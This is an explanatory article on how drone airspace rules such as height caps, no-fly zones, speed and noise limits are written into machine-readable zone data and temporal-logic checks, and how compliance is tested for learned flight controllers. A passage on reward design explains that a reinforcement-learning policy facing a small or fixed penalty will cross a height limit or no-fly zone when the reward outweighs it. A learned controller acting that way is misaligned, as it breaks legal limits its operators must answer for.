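# Airspace rules as constraints for autonomous drones, and how compliance is checked when the flight controller is learned

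## What the rules ask of a drone, and what a learned flight controller is

Airspace rules for drones are legal limits on where, when, how fast and with whose permission an unmanned aircraft may fly. Legislators wrote most of them assuming that a human pilot on the ground would keep the aircraft within them. Many drones now steer themselves for part or all of a flight, and some do so using a neural network, which is software that engineers train instead of programming its behaviour directly. These drones must still follow the rules, and somebody must be able to check that they do.

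Suppose a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, is carrying a parcel six kilometres across a European town. The direct route crosses a prison, and the airspace above it is a no-fly zone: a volume, often limited in time, that a drone may not enter without authorisation. Going round uses more battery. Flying higher would give more clearance over the rooftops, but the operator's permit caps height at 120 metres and speed at 15 metres per second, even when the parcel is late. The last kilometre runs over a residential district with a noise standard, so the thirtieth delivery of the day may be unlawful even if the first was lawful. The drone is in breach whenever its true state violates one of these limits, whether or not harm follows.

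### What the rules constrain

Height limits and no-fly zones limit where a drone can fly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), sets a ceiling of 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground. A drone within 400 feet of a structure may fly up to 400 feet above the structure's top. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) requires drones in its lowest-risk "open" category to stay within 120 metres of the closest point of the earth's surface.

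The American speed limit is 87 knots (about 45 metres per second) over the ground, so a tailwind counts towards it. A distance limit can also depend on speed. In one European subcategory, the drone must stay at least 30 metres from bystanders, but the pilot may reduce this to 5 metres with a low-speed mode switched on, after considering the weather and the aircraft's performance.

Rules about time determine when other rules apply. A zone has a period of validity, a temporary restriction begins and ends by official notice, and specific lighting requirements apply at night.

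Some rules limit an accumulated effect. Noise rules, for example, usually limit the average sound level over some period, so an inspector can learn very little from one quiet pass about whether an operator complies. The European Commission lets member states set environmental standards for a zone and requires operators of riskier flights to give their pilots guidelines for planning routes that minimise nuisance to people and animals.

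Unlike the other rules, a permission requirement can make one flight legal and an identical flight illegal because only one operator has a permit. Near airports, the FAA requires prior authorisation from air traffic control, and in prohibited or restricted areas the agency in charge has to agree. EASA (2021), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes zones where a park authority or the owner of an industrial site gives the authorisation, and others that relax the ordinary limits, for instance by letting every drone fly above 120 metres.

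The information a drone would need to check its own compliance depends on the type of rule. For limits on position and speed, it needs a map and a good estimate of its own state. For time restrictions, it needs a clock and current notices. For limits on accumulated effects, it needs a record of earlier flights, perhaps including those of other companies. Permissions are recorded in an external database, so onboard sensors can't detect them.

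### Whom the rules bind

European law divides the duties between those who operate a drone and those who make it. Regulation 2019/947 requires the operator (the person or firm that runs the drone) and the remote pilot to look up the zones before take-off, keep the drone's zone data current and respect the limits in flight. A companion regulation covers the drone as a product. EASA's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* lists what a manufacturer must build in before a drone may carry a class label from C0 to C6.

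| Class | Take-off mass | Speed limit | Height limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | under 250 g | 19 m/s in level flight | 120 m above take-off point |
| C1 | under 900 g, or under 80 joules to a head on impact | 19 m/s in level flight | 120 m above take-off point, or a limiter set to 120 m or to a value the pilot selects |
| C2 | under 4 kg | none, but a selectable 3 m/s mode | as C1 |
| C3 | under 25 kg | none | as C1 |
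| C4 | under 25 kg | none | none |
| C5 | under 25 kg | none, but a selectable 5 m/s mode | none |
| C6 | under 25 kg | 50 m/s over the ground | none, but see below |

The operator's height limit is measured from the ground, while the aircraft's built-in limit is measured from its take-off point. Suppose a C0 drone takes off from a hill 100 metres high and flies well out over the plain, 60 metres above its starting point. It is at half its built-in limit but 160 metres above the ground, so the operator is 40 metres over the legal limit even though the manufacturer has fully met the class rule.

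Classes C1 to C3 must also have geo-awareness, a function that warns the pilot when the drone is about to breach a zone but need not prevent the breach. The annex requires prevention only for C6, where the aircraft must have a means of staying inside a volume the operator has programmed. C4 excludes nearly all automatic control that affects the flight path, so a drone whose network chooses the path cannot carry that label.

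The FAA's Part 107 places almost all responsibility on the pilot, who must obey the speed and height limits, ensure that the flight complies with all applicable rules, and be able to direct the aircraft so that it does. European law calls an operation autonomous when the remote pilot cannot intervene, and it requires the operator to allocate the pilot's duties in some other way. *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Jagannath, Jagannath and colleagues, 2020) gives a five-level scale on which a level-four drone can fly without its operator. Because the operator can still take over, its flight would not count as autonomous under the European definition.

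The parcel flight fits neither the open category nor Part 107, since both require someone to keep the drone in sight. In Europe the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Part 108, the general American rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### The layers of flight control

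A delivery drone turns an order to deliver a parcel into current in its four motors through several layers of software, each of which makes the instruction more detailed. A route planner picks waypoints. A position controller turns the next waypoint into a velocity command, say 10 metres per second to the north-east, and then into a tilt, because a quadcopter moves sideways by leaning. An attitude controller works out how fast the body should rotate to reach that tilt, a rate controller works out the torque, or turning force, needed for that rotation, and a mixer sets how much each motor contributes. Grob and Bresciani, maintainers of the open-source autopilot PX4, list the lower layers in this order in their slides on multicopter control.

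PX4's *Controller Diagrams* documents the standard arrangement, in which engineers write these lower layers by hand as a mix of P and PID controllers. A P controller corrects in proportion to the error. A PID controller adds a term for the error that has built up over time and another for how fast the error is changing. Each term has a gain, a number whose meaning an engineer can explain.

Learned controllers have replaced some of these layers and left others mostly alone:

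- **Route planner.** Hand-written search is still the norm. The usual methods are A\*, which looks for the cheapest path across a map, and RRT, which grows random branches from the start until one reaches the goal.
- **Velocity commands.** Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, trained a network that outputs a desired velocity, which a hand-written controller then tracks. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, did much the same with a network that sends velocities and turn rates to PX4. Both worked in simulated forests.
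- **Attitude and motors.** Networks tend to take over these layers together. Sindre Hegre and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025), replaced the whole cascade with a network that sets motor speeds directly. The network in PX4's *RAPTOR* module also covers control end to end, and it works on many quadcopters without retuning. PX4's developers label the module experimental.

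Which layer of the controller is learned affects how easily its output can be limited and checked. If a network outputs velocities, a few hand-written lines of code can cap them before they are passed on. If it outputs motor speeds, there is no velocity to cap, and a checker would have to work out how those motor speeds will affect the flight path. Even a capped velocity is only a command, which the drone may not follow immediately. The simulated drone in Lee's tests took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new command, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 3.6 metres.

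### Neural networks, policies and rewards

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. As Jagannath and colleagues set it out, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds a list of offsets *b* and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function *A*:

*h* = *A*(*Wx* + *b*)

The output *h* is the input to the next layer, so a three-layer network computes *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))). Without the function *A*, any number of layers would reduce to a single multiplication. Training is the search for weights and offsets that make the formula useful.

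The network that Zhang and colleagues trained takes in 144 distance readings from a laser scanner (36 directions at four elevations), the direction to the goal, and the drone's attitude, velocity and rotation. It outputs three velocity commands, for flying forwards, sideways and up. A mapping like this, from what the drone observes to what it commands, is called a policy.

One way to find a good policy is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error rather than from examples of correct commands. The network flies in a simulator, and a program that the designers wrote gives each step a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that commands that led to better scores than expected become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

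Designers therefore use the reward to specify what they want the drone to do. In Zhang and colleagues' reward, the drone gains points for speed towards the goal and for distance from obstacles, and loses them for jerky changes of velocity. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for a collision and 20 for leaving the permitted space. It also loses points for flying too high. This penalty grows with the square of the excess, so the penalty at five metres over the limit is 25 times the penalty at one metre over.

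With a height limit in this form, flying one metre too high brings only a small penalty, and a policy that gains more reward than it loses by flying there will tend to do so. A fixed penalty has the same weakness. If a designer deducted 20 points for cutting through a no-fly zone and let the flight go on, the shortcut would increase the expected score whenever it raised the chance of reaching a 100-point goal by more than 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues keep the drone from gaining this way by ending the flight when it leaves the permitted space, and they also train the policy under a separate limit on collisions and severe boundary violations.

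### Why reading a learned controller does not settle the matter

A hand-written height limit can be a single line of code that sets any climb command to zero when the height is 120 metres or more. An engineer who reads the line can see what it does and that it acts too late. A drone that climbs at 5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop, so braking should start at about 117 metres. Real autopilots are far longer and have bugs of their own, but an engineer still has a place in the code to look for the rule.

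A learned controller has no such place. Its code multiplies and adds, and the same code would run a policy that respects a height limit or one that ignores it; only the weights would differ. Lee's network has 18 million trainable parameters, which anyone can download, but no single parameter encodes a rule such as "turn back here".

Lee trained the first policy by imitation, another common method, in which the network learns to reproduce an expert's commands. The expert was a planning program with information that the network lacked, and the training data was about 5.5 million frames of its flights. On expert flights held out of training, the network's velocity commands were typically within 0.02 metres per second of the expert's, but the network completed none of the 60 missions it then flew by itself.

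To find out why, Lee took the network's inputs from one moment of flight and replaced one of them with its value from another moment. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the command by a median of 0.01 metres per second, while replacing the drone's own previous command changed it by 0.85. The network had learned to repeat its last command, which is nearly always about right while an expert is flying but useless once the expert stops. When Lee withheld the previous command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead. Lee found the fault by running the network on altered inputs rather than by reading the network. The flights were simulated, among trees, and did not involve airspace law. Still, a controller that barely uses its destination can score almost perfectly on an accuracy test, and such a controller could also ignore a zone boundary.

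Inspecting a learned controller's inputs can sometimes show that it cannot follow a rule on its own. The inputs that Zhang and colleagues chose do not include the drone's position on a map. A no-fly zone has no surface for a laser to hit, so that policy cannot detect which side of the boundary the drone is on, whatever its weights are. Another layer would have to keep the drone out, most likely the route planner through its choice of goals.

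### Compliance and safety

Whether a drone crashes is weak evidence of whether it followed the rules. The European Commission allows zones for privacy, data protection and environmental reasons as well as safety, so a drone that crosses the corner of a restricted nature reserve is in breach even if the reserve is empty and nobody is endangered. Research on learned flight mostly measures something other than compliance. Lee, for example, reports completed missions, crashes and timeouts, and a policy could do well on all three while repeatedly flying through restricted airspace over prisons.

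A drone can also fly dangerously while staying within the numeric limits on speed and height. Just under 55 pounds and flying at 87 knots, it carries about 25,000 joules, some 300 times the 80 joules in the C1 class rule, and it can pass close to a playground without exceeding either limit. The FAA covers such cases with a general ban on careless or reckless operation, but the ban has no numeric threshold that a program could check against a sensor reading.

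The rule to stay out of a no-fly zone can conflict with the need to avoid other aircraft. For example, a drone at the edge of a zone may have to enter it to avoid an oncoming helicopter. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the FAA lets the pilot deviate from any rule in Part 107 to the extent needed to respond. But that permission applies to a human pilot, and it is much less clear how a designer should build it into a policy that has to act before any pilot can.

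### The main views on securing compliance

Specialists disagree about how to ensure that a drone with a learned controller obeys airspace rules. The oldest answer, and the one closest to current law, is to leave compliance to the operator, who plans the flight, supervises it and answers for any breach. Many control engineers prefer a runtime shield, a separate module that checks each command in flight and changes those that would lead to a breach. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning try to train the controller to obey by counting breaches and keeping the count under a limit while the policy learns. Specialists in formal verification want a mathematical proof that, from a stated set of starting states, the network cannot steer the drone into a zone it must not enter. Others doubt that such proofs will reach real aircraft soon and would instead fly the controller many times and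 report how often it breaches the rules.

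## How a no-fly zone is written for a machine

All of these approaches assume that some software has the zone's location. An authority usually defines a zone in words, giving a place, a distance, a height, a date and an office to ask for permission. A drone's computer compares numbers, so somebody has to turn the words into coordinates, heights and clock times, and often has to settle points the legal text leaves open.

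### The European format

Article 15 of Regulation 2019/947 requires EU states that define drone zones to publish them, with their periods of validity, in "a common unique digital format". EASA's *Drone guidance extended and updated to support safe drone operations* (2022) identifies ED-269 as the standard for this format. EUROCAE, a non-profit body that writes standards for aviation equipment, published ED-269 in 2020. The standard covers geofences, the software boundaries that a drone compares with its position, and one chapter sets out a data model for zones.

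Dubet's *EUROCAE ED-269 update in support of U-Space concept* explains why EUROCAE then moved the data model into a separate document. States that had started using the model wanted changes. The EU was also setting up U-space, airspace with digital traffic services for drones, where zones may have to change during the day. EUROCAE published the new document, *Technical Specification for Geographical Zones and U-Space data provision and exchange*, known as ED-318, in 2024. The specification costs 125 euros for anyone outside EUROCAE, although the zones themselves are public.

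Switzerland, which applies the EU drone rules, has published its own version of the model. *Zone geografiche UAS* (Imoberdorf and Poli, 2025) lists that version's fields.

**Shape.** A zone is either a polygon, which may have holes, or a point with a radius in metres.

A zone's lower and upper height limits are in metres, and each has its own reference. AGL means height above the ground, and AMSL means altitude above mean sea level. WGS84 means height above an ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that satellite receivers measure from. The earlier Swiss model, geo.admin.ch's *UASGeographicalZone V1*, followed ED-269 and offered only AGL and AMSL.

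**Validity.** A zone can have a start and an end, with a schedule by day of the week between them. The schedule can use clock times or sunrise and sunset. A zone with no start or end is permanent.

The type of restriction has one of five values: prohibited, authorisation required, conditional, no restriction, or U-space. A separate code gives the reason for the zone, such as air traffic, privacy, nature or noise.

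The record names an authority and its role, which determines whether the operator must get its permission, must notify it, or may contact it for information. Another field gives the minimum notice in days, hours and minutes.

Some of the content is still written for people. One Swiss restriction code, REC02b, stands for a sentence saying that drones over 250 grams need an exemption permit. Imoberdorf and Poli give it the type "authorisation required" and don't encode the weight limit as a separate number. Software that reads only the type would therefore turn away a 200-gram drone that may lawfully enter. To prevent this, a programmer would also have to build in the meaning of REC02b.

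A few countries are well into the move to ED-318. Switzerland adopted a model based on ED-269 in 2022 and replaced it with one based on ED-318 in March 2025. In Spain, ENAIRE's *Especificación de intercambio de datos de Zonas Geográficas UAS* (2024) lists ED-318 among its reference documents for the bodies that supply zone data. EASA has built a map in the new format, but it covers only Ireland and Spain, and the agency says not to plan flights with it. Ireland's aviation authority, the IAA, publishes its zones as a data file, but in *UAS Geographical Zones* it marks the file "reference only, not to be used for navigation" and tells operators to also check current notices before each flight. The IAA also warns that zones may overlap, so a program cannot stop at the first zone it finds.

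A drone that followed such a file exactly would be relying on data whose publisher disclaims that use. Outdated zone data is a separate problem, as is the dispute over whether the pilot or the aircraft should act on the data.

### American zone data

American operators use several sources of airspace information. The legal text of a temporary restriction appears in a NOTAM, an official notice to pilots. The FAA publishes downloadable map data through its UAS Data Delivery System and shows temporary restrictions on a public map. B4UFLY tells pilots where they may fly, and LAANC automates approval to fly near airports.

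A no-fly zone can be legally in force without appearing on any map. In January 2026 the FAA barred drones from flying within 3,000 feet to the side of, or 1,000 feet above, certain government buildings and vehicles. The notice gave no coordinates, activation times or end date (Commercial UAV News, 2026). The zone's shape is easy to encode, but its centre could be an unmarked vehicle driving through a city. DroneXL (2026) found that none of the usual planning tools showed the restriction, because showing it would have revealed where federal agents were. In April the FAA replaced the ban with an advisory to exercise caution near such vehicles.

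Fixed sites are much easier to map. In May 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed letting critical sites, such as refineries, power plants, amusement parks and state prisons, request a drone restriction. Congress had ordered such a process ten years earlier. Each restriction would have to lie entirely within the site's property lines and would normally reach 400 feet above the ground, or higher where a structure exceeds 300 feet. It would be active all year, or for up to 290 consecutive days. The FAA would publish a legal description of each zone and show it on a public website, and drone makers could use the database. To estimate costs, the agency assumed that more than 9,000 sites would obtain a restriction.

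The FAA calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign". It would not physically block drones or authorise the site to set up a geofence or use jamming. Many commercial operators could still cross a standard zone if they broadcast their identity, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time. A special zone, for sites with a credible security threat, would require permission from the responsible agency and approval from the FAA. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* that the public had until 5 August to comment. Drone industry groups wanted access kept open for inspection and farming, while the chemical industry welcomed the proposal.

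### Encoding the border restriction

A restriction that took effect on 16 October 2026 along the US-Mexico border looks about as simple as a zone can be. Ryan (2026), in *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*, described it as extending one nautical mile north of the border, from the surface to 400 feet above the ground. In El Paso, according to Gallegos (2026), in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*, it covers a central plaza, a football stadium and most of the university. With the ED-318 fields, a record might look like this:

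| Field | Entry | What the encoder has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Strip 1,852 m deep on the US side | Where the border runs, and what "north" means |
| Lower limit | 0 m above ground | Little |
| Upper limit | 122 m above ground | Which terrain map to use |
| Validity | 16 October 2026 to October 2027 | The exact times, and in which time zone |
| Type | Authorisation required | Who already has authorisation |
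| Authority | US Customs and Border Protection | How much notice to give |

The phrase "north of the border" doesn't work as a definition of a no-fly zone in the south-western corner of New Mexico, where the US-Mexico border runs due south for about 50 kilometres with the United States to its west. If an encoder copied the border and shifted it one nautical mile north, that stretch would get no strip. *Drone TFR Takes Effect for Entire U.S.-Mexico Border* (Daleo, 2026) instead uses "within 1 nm" of the border, which translates better. An encoder can define the zone as every point on the US side less than 1,852 metres from the line.

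From El Paso to the Gulf of Mexico, the US-Mexico border follows the Rio Grande, and a 1970 treaty places it in the middle of the river's channel. As the river slowly erodes one bank, the border moves with it, so stored coordinates become outdated.

West of El Paso the border is a surveyed line, which the treaty of 1853 ran 100 miles (161 kilometres) due west along a line of latitude. If an encoder stores only the two end points, some programs join them along the line of latitude and others along the shortest path over the curved earth. The shortest path bulges northwards, and halfway along it is roughly 300 metres from the line of latitude. The gap shrinks with the square of the edge's length, so with a stored point every five kilometres it is about 30 centimetres.

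Height is another source of error. A drone can find its height above the ground by subtracting the height of the terrain from the height its satellite receiver reports, but both must be measured from the same surface. Around El Paso, the WGS84 ellipsoid lies roughly 25 metres above mean sea level, so a program that combines a satellite height measured from the ellipsoid with a sea-level terrain map will place the drone 25 metres too low. A drone 130 metres above the ground will seem to be at 105. The encoder could avoid terrain maps by fixing one ceiling for the whole city, but Mount Cristo Rey, on the border just west of El Paso, rises more than 200 metres above the river, so its summit would be higher than a ceiling set 122 metres above the river.

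This ceiling hardly matters for most drones, because Part 107 keeps them below 400 feet, but it does matter near tall buildings, where Part 107 lets them fly higher. A drone inspecting the roof of a 90-metre tower could lawfully hover at 130 metres, just above the restricted strip, although it would need permission to climb through the strip.

Ryan noted that the government's announcement did not say how long the restriction would last, while Daleo gave an end date of October 2027. Someone encoding the restriction from the announcement alone might have left the end date empty. The Swiss profile also expects local time, and the border crosses three time zones, so a single end time without a UTC offset would lift the restriction in Texas before California.

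The record only partly encodes the word "unauthorised". Operators need permission from Customs and Border Protection, so the type and authority are easy to fill in, but the record does not list which operators have been approved. ED-318 allows a variant of a zone customised for one operator, which could in principle carry a permission, but Imoberdorf and Poli left this option out of the Swiss profile. Without it, both the drone and anyone watching from the ground need a second source of data. Ryan reported that in February, before the restriction existed, military personnel near Fort Hancock, Texas, mistakenly shot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection.

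### Testing whether a drone is inside

Once the zone is a list of corners, the drone's computer must check many times a minute whether the drone is inside it. Checking a circular zone takes one comparison, because the drone is inside if its distance from the centre is less than the radius. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, note that circles take little computation but fit complicated sites badly. The smallest circle around a rectangular site of 400 by 100 metres covers more than three times the site's area.

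For polygons the usual method is ray crossing. The program draws an imaginary line from the drone in one direction, say due east, and counts how many edges it crosses. An odd number means that the drone is inside and an even number that it is outside. With the drone at (*p*, *q*), an edge from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂) counts as crossed if exactly one of its ends lies above the height *q* and

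*p* < *x*₁ + (*q* − *y*₁)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*y*₂ − *y*₁)

The right-hand side is the place where the edge meets the line, so the inequality checks that the crossing is east of the drone.

The phrase "exactly one of its ends lies above" prevents an error when the line passes through a corner. Suppose a drone is at the centre of a diamond-shaped zone with corners 50 metres to the north, east, south and west. The line due east passes through the eastern corner, where two edges meet. A program that counts both edges gets two and wrongly reports that the drone is outside. Under the rule above, the edge going up from that corner counts and the edge going down does not, so the total is one.

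The rule is arbitrary at the boundary. In a square zone, a drone exactly on the western edge counts as inside and one exactly on the eastern edge as outside. If a flight computer stores longitude as a 32-bit number, a common format with about seven significant digits, the smallest step near El Paso is about 0.7 metres on the ground. Because of this rounding, a drone hovering at the edge may switch between "inside" and "outside" without really moving.

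NASA's PolyCARP library contains algorithms for polygons, including tests of whether a point is inside one and whether a moving aircraft will enter one. To avoid bugs, the developers proved the algorithms correct in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Programmers can also set a margin around a polygon's edges, where a point counts as neither definitely inside nor definitely outside.

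Those proofs treat coordinates as exact real numbers, but a flight computer rounds them. Moscato, Titolo and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, showed that rounding can make a program take the wrong branch and give a wrong answer even for a point far from every edge. They generated a version that warns whenever rounding might have changed the result, and proved that its other answers are correct. Such a proof takes the corners and the drone's position as given, so it cannot prevent errors caused by a border drawn 300 metres off.

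### Signed distance

Another drawback of a yes-or-no test is that its result changes only once the drone is already in breach. Signed distance, the distance to the zone's boundary, gives a warning before that. It is positive outside the zone and negative inside.

To compute it for a polygon, the program finds the nearest point on each edge, keeps the shortest of these distances, and takes the sign from the ray-crossing test. For an edge from *a* to *b* and a drone at *r*, the nearest point is *a* + *t*(*b* − *a*), where

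*t* = (*r* − *a*)·(*b* − *a*) / |*b* − *a*|²

and the program replaces *t* by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it is greater than 1. Otherwise it might measure to a point beyond the end of the edge.

To account for height, let *h* be the signed horizontal distance to the zone's boundary and *v* the signed vertical distance, which for the border strip is the height above ground minus 122 metres. If either is negative, the drone's signed distance is the larger of the two. If both are positive, the drone is above the zone and to the side of it, and its distance to the top edge is √(*h*² + *v*²). This calculation assumes the ground near the drone is level.

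A drone flying 60 metres above the ground and 1,900 metres from the border has *h* = 48 and *v* = −62, so it is 48 metres clear of the zone. If it moves to 1,800 metres from the border, *h* becomes −52 and it is 52 metres inside the zone.

Signed distance can also be misleading. A drone 60 metres above the ground and 300 metres from the border has a signed distance of −62 metres, because the nearest boundary is the ceiling, 62 metres above it. Software that steered the drone out through the nearest boundary would make it climb, which in most places would breach Part 107's height limit. If the software measured only horizontal distance, it would steer the drone south into Mexico, since the northern edge is 1,552 metres away. The encoder therefore has to add the general height limit and Mexican airspace as separate restrictions.

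### Buffers

The drone's position estimate is approximate, and its stored boundary may be slightly off. Designers therefore add a buffer around the zone. With signed distance, they don't need to draw a new polygon, because the drone can react when the distance falls below the buffer width *B* instead of below zero.

How large should *B* be? A simple estimate adds up the errors:

*B* = *m* + *kσ* + *sτ*

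Here *m* is the largest error expected in the map, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the position error, measured towards the boundary. The factor *k* sets how unlikely a breach should be, *s* is the drone's speed and *τ* is the time the check takes. Suppose the map is accurate to 5 metres and *σ* is 3 metres. If the position error follows a bell curve, *k* = 3.09 leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that it exceeds *kσ*, or 9.3 metres. Vagal and colleagues measured about 0.27 seconds per check on a cheap drone built around a Raspberry Pi, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 4 metres in that time. The total is about 18 metres, before any allowance for braking.

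The standard deviation might be 10 metres between tall buildings, which block and reflect satellite signals, and the same sum then gives 40 metres. Tightening the requirement from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 5 metres under an open sky and about 17 in the city. Even that may be too little, because reflections can produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts.

Every metre of buffer takes away airspace that the law leaves open, and small zones grow most in proportion. On the border strip, 18 metres adds 1 percent to the depth. Around a square prison site 400 metres across, the closed area grows like this:

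| Buffer | Extra area closed |
| --- | --- |
| 18 m | 19% |
| 40 m | 43% |
| 100 m | 120% |

Buffers affect the gaps between zones more. If two restricted sites are 60 metres apart, an 18-metre buffer around each leaves a 24-metre corridor, and a 40-metre buffer around each closes it. Vagal and colleagues warn that overlapping buffers in cities could block routes and make some destinations unreachable. The parcel flight in the previous section could need a detour longer than its battery allows.

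One method wraps a boundary around the mapped points of a site, with an adjustable setting for how tightly it follows them. Across 1,309 geofences in an English urban area, it enclosed sites more closely than automatically drawn polygons did, but took one or two seconds longer to prepare the shapes. People judged the fit by eye, and the paper gives no overall figure for accuracy. A tighter boundary helps only where the law protects just the building. If the zone follows the property line, as the FAA proposes for fixed sites, the drone has to keep out of the car park too.

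An authority may also enlarge a zone to allow for drones that stray, and a manufacturer who does not know this will add a second margin for the same error. The Swiss profile has a field for cautions about data quality, but it holds free text, so a program cannot use it to set *m*.

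## How speed limits, noise limits and exceptions are written

A drone can use signed distance to work out where it is relative to a zone, but many rules also depend on what it does there and when. A speed limit may apply only inside a zone, and a drone may have to receive a permit before it crosses the boundary. Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. Noise limits, exceptions and vaguely worded duties are harder to write this way.

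### A speed limit in temporal logic

Take a rule for a slow zone: inside the zone, a drone's speed must not exceed 5 metres per second. With *s* for the signed distance to the zone in metres and *v* for the speed in metres per second, the rule becomes

always (*s* ≥ 0 or *v* ≤ 5)

The formula uses "or" instead of "if" because "if the drone is inside, it flies slowly" means the same as "the drone is outside, or it flies slowly".

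As Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, computer scientists first used temporal logic to check programs, treating time as a series of steps. A later version, signal temporal logic (STL), handles quantities that change continuously, such as speed, and allows time limits such as "within 60 seconds". Its inventors designed it for monitoring recorded signals, which include flight logs.

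STL also gives each flight a score, called robustness, for how far the flight kept or broke the rule. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the steps. The condition *s* ≥ 0 scores *s*, and *v* ≤ 5 scores 5 − *v*. "Or" takes the larger of two scores and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", one for each moment, so it takes the minimum over time, as *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains. For the slow zone this gives

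robustness = minimum over time of max(*s*, 5 − *v*)

Suppose the log of a flight has three entries:

| Signed distance *s* | Speed *v* | 5 − *v* | Larger of *s* and 5 − *v* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | −5 | 12 |
| −3 m | 4 m/s | 1 | 1 |
| −6 m | 5.5 m/s | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The lowest score is −0.5, so the flight broke the rule by half a metre per second. In the first entry, the drone flew at twice the limit, but it was 12 metres outside the zone, where the limit doesn't apply.

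A positive score always means that the flight kept the rule, and a negative score that it broke it, as *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) sets out. A score of exactly zero can mean either. A drone flying at exactly 5 metres per second inside the zone scores zero and is lawful, but it would also score zero under a rule that required speeds below 5, which it would break. The score also covers only the moments in the log, so a drone that flies at 15 metres per second and records its state once a second could cut a 10-metre corner of the zone between two entries.

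Rules with deadlines are easy to get wrong. Suppose a zone becomes active while a drone is inside it, and the drone has 60 seconds to leave. An engineer might write

always (if the zone becomes active, then eventually, within 60 seconds, *s* ≥ 0)

"Eventually" takes the maximum over the 60 seconds, because one moment outside is enough. A drone that leaves and comes straight back would therefore pass. To prevent this, the engineer could require the drone to be outside within 60 seconds and always stay outside from then on. But that version bans the drone from the area even after the zone expires, so the formula also needs an "until".

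### Why the scores need a common scale

The slow-zone formula compares metres with metres per second. This doesn't affect a pass-or-fail check, because changing the units never changes the sign of the score. But the units matter when designers use the score to rank flights or choose between routes.

Compare a drone 6 metres inside the zone at 5.5 metres per second with one 0.8 metres inside at 9 metres per second:

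| Flight | Score with m and m/s | Score with m and km/h | Score in typical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m inside, 5.5 m/s | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 0.8 m inside, 9 m/s | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.27 |

The second flight looks worse when speed is measured in metres per second, but switching to kilometres per hour makes the first look worse. The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a reference amount before comparing them. The last column divides distance by 3 metres and speed by 0.5 metres per second, treating these as the typical errors of the drone's sensors. The second drone's score of −0.27 then means that it was in breach by about a quarter of a typical position error, so its true position may have been outside. Other reference amounts could change the ranking again, and the logic does not determine which amounts are right.

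The minimum also ignores duration. A drone that exceeds the limit by half a metre per second for one second scores the same as one that does so for ten minutes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several proposed alternative definitions that replace the ordinary minimum and maximum with other functions.

### Why noise is different

"Noise limit" can mean two things. The first is a limit on a drone type's sound power, the acoustic energy it emits each second. A laboratory can measure this before the drone goes on sale, and European product rules set such limits for some drone classes. The second is a limit on what people hear at a particular place, usually averaged over hours or a whole day.

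A quiet type of drone doesn't guarantee a quiet street, because the noise there also depends on how close the drones fly and how many pass. For example, a hovering drone with a sound power of 80 decibels (dB) produces about 39 dB at 30 metres and 33 dB at 60 metres in open air, since the level drops by 6 dB each time the distance doubles.

To add up flights, acousticians use the sound exposure level, or SEL. This is the level that a flight would have if all its sound energy at the listening point arrived in one second. To get the average level over an hour, one adds the energies and spreads them over 3,600 seconds:

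average level = 10 log₁₀(10^(SEL₁/10) + 10^(SEL₂/10) + …) − 35.56

The last number is 10 log₁₀(3600). Murthy, Clarke and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management*, where UAM stands for urban air mobility, meaning air taxis and delivery aircraft over cities. If each overflight has an SEL of 70 dB, ten flights in an hour produce an average level of about 44 dB over that hour, and twenty produce about 47 dB. A limit of 45 dB would therefore allow eleven of these flights in an hour, and an identical twelfth flight would break it.

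The noise limit can be written in temporal logic as "always, average level ≤ 45", but the average level is not part of any one drone's state. The twelfth drone on the street has the same position, speed and motor power as the first, so these values cannot be used to determine whether the street is still under its limit.

The rule's author must also specify whether an hour means a clock hour or a rolling hour. If each clock hour counts separately, eleven flights just before 11:00 and eleven just after would all be lawful. Averaged over a rolling hour that includes all 22 flights, the noise level is about 48 dB.

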